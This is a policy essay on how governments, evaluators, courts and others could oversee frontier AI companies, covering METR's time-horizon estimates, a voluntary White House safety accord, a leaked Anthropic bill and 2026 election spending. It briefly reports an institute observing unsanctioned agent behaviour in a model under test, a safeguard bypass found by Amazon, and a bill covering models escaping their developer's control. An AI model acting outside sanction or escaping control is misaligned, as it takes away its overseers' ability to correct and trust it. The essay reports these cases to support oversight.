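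It is less clear what the tasks represent. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, which makes training easier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the faster progress it measured was mostly in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

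The figure is also lower for work inside companies. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon much closer to three hours than to 27. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real-world ability is lower, and growing more slowly, than forecasts based on METR's trend suggest. He is probably right about messy office work, but the trend is a better guide to the danger from Calder's model, because an agent attacking a hospital's computers gets a clear signal when it succeeds.

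A horizon 32 times longer also doesn't make a model 32 times more capable or dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A model might double its horizon without gaining any skill that matters to a hospital, then gain the decisive skill with the next small improvement. The trend could also change. Naam's data suggest slower growth, while METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is speeding up its own development.

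Delay would be a concern even if METR's estimate were well off. If the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would still grow almost sixfold in 18 months. By then, a law that listed particular tests for Calder's model would apply to a model that Calder had stopped selling. A law that required an evaluator to examine each new model with the best tests available would stay useful for much longer. The calculation also doesn't apply to the draft's emergency power, which would begin almost immediately.

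Evaluators have their own delays. By the time METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, the company had finished training two newer ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's work took 11 weeks (77 days). A study that long would fit within the 90-day wait at the upper end of Amodei's proposal, but not within a 60-day wait or the 14 days that Anthropic is trying.

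### How outsiders could keep up

Governments can hire people who understand the models. Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT, led safety at the US government's model-testing agency from 2024 to 2026, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident of unsanctioned agent behaviour while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. A government institute can also compare rival companies' secrets without passing them on, which is hard for an evaluator working under a separate agreement with each company. But politicians can interfere with a government institute, as they have with the American agency.

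Evaluators embedded in a company could work with less delay. They would need the right to publish their conclusions and to disclose when a redaction had affected those conclusions. METR had that right at Anthropic but not in the OpenAI pilot.

Employees can remove the obstacles of both access and expertise, because they already have the facts and understand them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said publicly that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. He thought rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture, and thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, because determined companies can game any rule. Someone who has resigned no longer sees the records, so an employee who can report a danger and keep the job is more useful to outsiders.

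California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager. It doesn't name outside evaluators. Adding approved evaluators to the people it protects would have given Korbak and Balesni a clearer position, though it still wouldn't have protected anyone who shared trade secrets unrelated to safety.

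### Judging ends and judging mechanisms

Outsiders need much less technical knowledge to judge questions about AI's ends, such as how much risk to accept and for whose benefit, than questions about its mechanisms, such as whether Calder's model can break into a hospital or whether Calder's monitoring would catch it.

Suppose an evaluator estimates that releasing Calder's model would prevent ten separate hospital shutdowns a year by helping hospitals find security holes. It puts the chance that criminals use the model to shut down 200 hospitals at once at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. On average, that attack would cause between 0.2 and 2 shutdowns, so the release looks worthwhile by that measure. Neighbouring hospitals can absorb the patients of one that closes, though, and nobody could absorb the patients of 200. Calder's engineers have no special skill in deciding whether to accept a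 small chance of a mass shutdown to prevent the separate ones, because that is not an engineering question.

The public can decide how much risk is tolerable only if experts give their estimates in a usable form. When Anthropic and METR agreed that a risk was "low", they combined an estimate with a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. A range of probabilities and a description of the harm would leave that judgment to others.

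| Outside party | What it can judge well | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Whether the evidence supports a company's safety claim | A public decision on how much risk is acceptable |
| Government institutes | The same, across rival companies and with secret information | The same, and protection from political pressure |
| Courts | Whether a company or regulator followed the law and had evidence for its decision | Expert testimony on the model |
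| Legislatures | How much risk to allow, who should bear it and what companies must report | Estimates that state their uncertainty |
| Citizens' assemblies | Trade-offs between kinds of harm, and how a chatbot should treat contested subjects | A briefing that no interested party controls |
| Nurses and other workers | Whether a tool works safely where they use it | Tests for faults that have not yet appeared |
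| Religious bodies | Whether a chatbot describes their faith fairly, and moral cases its makers overlooked | Facts about what the model does |

The division between goals and mechanisms isn't perfect, because people often change their minds about goals when they learn more about how the technology works. A citizen who would accept a certain risk from a model that Calder can switch off might refuse the same risk once thieves have copied the model.

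Policy goals also change more slowly than AI models. Parliament's 14-day limit on embryo research lasted for decades while laboratory techniques improved. Congress could decide in 2027 what chance of a mass hospital shutdown it would tolerate, and keep that limit for years while evaluators wrote new tests for each new model. But it couldn't set a limit for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. It would depend on an evaluator or an employee noticing the danger and being free to describe it.

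## Whether outside decisions can bind the companies

An evaluator who finds a danger in Calder's model needs somebody with the power to make Calder act on it. No law gave a federal body that power in the autumn of 2026. Eleven weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and after the White House accord was signed, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

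### A promise on one page

The companies promised controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and measures to stop their models from hacking other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) says the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the external auditors and what standards they will apply. If Calder had signed, it could hire a lenient auditor, ask it an easy question and still keep every promise. If it hired no auditor, it would face bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

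CNA reported that the companies also agreed at the December meeting to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline makes it easier to notice if they break the agreement, but the White House announced no consequence for missing it.

The accord could still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers by advertising an audit it never had. States are also making some of the same promises compulsory. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California passed a law in October on validating such auditors. The signatories accepted that Congress might turn their four steps into law "over time". However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from much the same companies in 2023.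 Three years later, Congress had not made those commitments binding.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a self-regulating body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, answer that FINRA works only because it enforces laws Congress passed and a government agency supervises it. The accord has neither laws to enforce nor an agency supervising it.

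The US government can force a company to act. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would require an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but complied with the order. When the department lifted it 18 days later, neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

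The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The government used compulsion in June without a published standard, and when it published one in September, it had no means of enforcing it.

### Whether a slowdown only moves the work

On the day he signed the accord, Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei accepts part of this view. He thinks a complete pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

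Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a law halves the American pace. If the Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would disappear in a year. The lead would last longer if the Chinese companies were partly copying American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

No country has tried this, so the evidence comes from smaller cases. Critics said the June shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, but it lasted only 18 days, which is too short to show much. Limits on data centres offer a better test. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that voters decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres against the industry in November. Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI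 policy* (Hashim, 2026). Trump had already suggested that opposition would push data centres overseas, and Elon Musk said putting them in space was starting to look appealing.

A limit on a building site therefore probably moves some of the work elsewhere, though finding another site takes time. A limit on sales is harder to escape. If the United States banned the sale of unsafe models to its hospitals, Calder would gain nothing by training its model in another country. But a sales rule would not affect a Chinese company willing to do without American customers.

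Limiting those companies would take an agreement with China. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump made clear that he wanted little more. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, since the United States was ahead.

American companies also risk antitrust suits if they slow down together. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress could remove that obstacle by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but only a law or a treaty can restrain a rival that refuses to join.

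### Capture, and a bill Anthropic did not mean to publish

David Sacks objects to compliance costs for small models as well as small companies. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argues that Amodei's November plan does not work "for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he had already complained that an Anthropic draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model.

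If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, so a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover many more companies. A revenue test like the one in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of them.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies the argument to the accord. The companies that signed it already have safety teams and board committees, so if Congress copied the accord into law, those companies would have written rules they already met. That is a fair warning about a future law, but the accord would be a strange way to shut out rivals, because its terms fall short of what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded.

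The leaked Anthropic bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is better evidence. The company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If Calder's model seemed likely to cause an attack that cost hospitals $400 million and seriously harmed 30 patients, the department could not block the model.

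Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the court would not have to defer to them or to the department. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Hashim thought it arguably made a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

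Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company had copied the damage threshold from California law, and that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply and rejects most of it, but credits the draft with one big improvement, letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described the revision as a promise.

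The draft looks more like an industry capturing regulation by getting a weak law passed before a strong one than like the kind of capture Sacks describes. He accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that are too expensive for small rivals, but the clauses that angered safety advocates would have made every frontier company harder to stop, including Anthropic's competitors.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was more sympathetic, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. After the events of June, Anthropic and its users had good reason to worry about such abuse.

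A company can be self-interested and right, so it is best to judge each clause regardless of who wrote it. Requiring a court order passes that test, because it would protect any company from a president with a grudge. Telling the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use fails, because it protects only the developer. Amodei's November principles, which included a power to block training, were much stronger than the October draft. The revised text will show whether the company has changed its position or just calls for stronger rules in essays than it supports in bills.

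### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The AI industry helped fund both. The table draws mainly on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
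| Backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Gage uses federal filings and gives lower totals of $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups together. Her figures cover only independent expenditures, meaning campaign spending that a group doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

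Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $21.3 million on one New York primary candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law and lost the primary.

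That victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, even though a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. A national swing to the Democrats explains much of this, so the defeats don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

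Money may have more influence after an election than during one. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a group that wants no law has an easier task than a group that wants a strong law, because it needs only enough allies to delay or weaken a bill.

### Models no licence can recall

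Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers belonging to the company and its partners. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded, even under the June order.

Sacks is right that a licence makes little sense for a small model that sorts a company's invoices. Safety advocates are also right that someone can download a small model, strip out its safeguards and adapt it for attacks. The amount of computing used to train a model doesn't distinguish these cases well. A regulator can't inspect every adapted copy, so it would do better to examine a powerful model before its developer publishes the weights, when one company can still hold it back.

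American law could require this of Calder, but not of a Chinese laboratory with no business in the United States. Delaying Calder's model would still help. If downloadable models are six months behind Calder's, and an authority holds Calder's model back on 1 March, hospitals have until about September to repair the security holes that model can find. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April had the same purpose.

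In the opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic casts suspicion on open-weight models because they threaten its business of selling closed ones. Anthropic does have that interest, but a rule that applied only above a tested level of danger would not affect most open models.

### Who could enforce a decision

The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and has restricted sales to China since 2022. Congress is negotiating three more measures, which would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lawmakers may add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year, The Business Times reported, and Anthropic and OpenAI support them.

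These controls would slow Chinese companies without making American companies more careful. The US government could instead require a licence for any data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but it has not done so. Towns and counties have used their power over building sites, mostly out of concern about electricity bills and local disruption. They can refuse a data centre, but they have no practical way to judge the models that will run in it.

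Injured people, state attorneys general and judges can bind the companies through liability. Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books in its training data. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, and to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they share human values. A judge may well hesitate to issue such a broad order, but it would bind OpenAI more tightly than anything Congress has passed.

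Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). A case like the attack on Hugging Face would closely fit that description.

**Government purchasing.** The Pentagon has used its buying power to punish a company for restraint. In March, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term usually kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A different administration could use the same power to require safety audits from every supplier. The accord did not make federal contracts depend on its audits, although that would have been an easy way to help enforce it.

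**Insurance.** An insurer can demand safeguards before it covers a company, or refuse to cover it. In late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. That puts pressure on the businesses that use Calder's model, but Calder can pay most claims itself and may not need a policy. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, and a similar requirement would give insurers real influence over AI companies. Insurers might still find the risk of a catastrophe too large and uncertain to price.

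**Shareholders.** Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since 19 November, but the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. Resolutions like the one the Sisters of St Joseph brought at Amazon could therefore embarrass the company but not force it to change. Securities law gives investors more power, because they can sue a listed company that misleads them about a serious risk. That gives Anthropic a reason to make its public safety claims accurate, but not to slow down, and many investors will want it to grow faster.

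### What moral pressure can do alone

Moral pressure works faster than most of these powers, but it usually changes smaller things. Employees' protests stopped Brockman's donation, and a few days of criticism made Anthropic promise to rewrite its bill. Public fear of AI also helped bring about the accord, since the White House called the meeting to address that fear. Because Trump opposed new restrictions, this pressure produced only a promise.

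In California, the legislature was willing to act on calls for outside guidance of AI. OpenAI dropped its opposition to the state's safety bills in September, according to AI Central, and by the end of October the law on auditors was in place. The bills already existed, and the summer's hacking incidents had given their supporters vivid examples. Like the campaigns for Oregon's minimum wage and Cambridge's laboratory rules, this one succeeded where a public authority was willing to impose binding rules.

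House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, The National Law Review notes. The companies can decline for now, but after January the committees will be able to subpoena their records.

Passing a law will be harder. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats and 259 House seats and all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.
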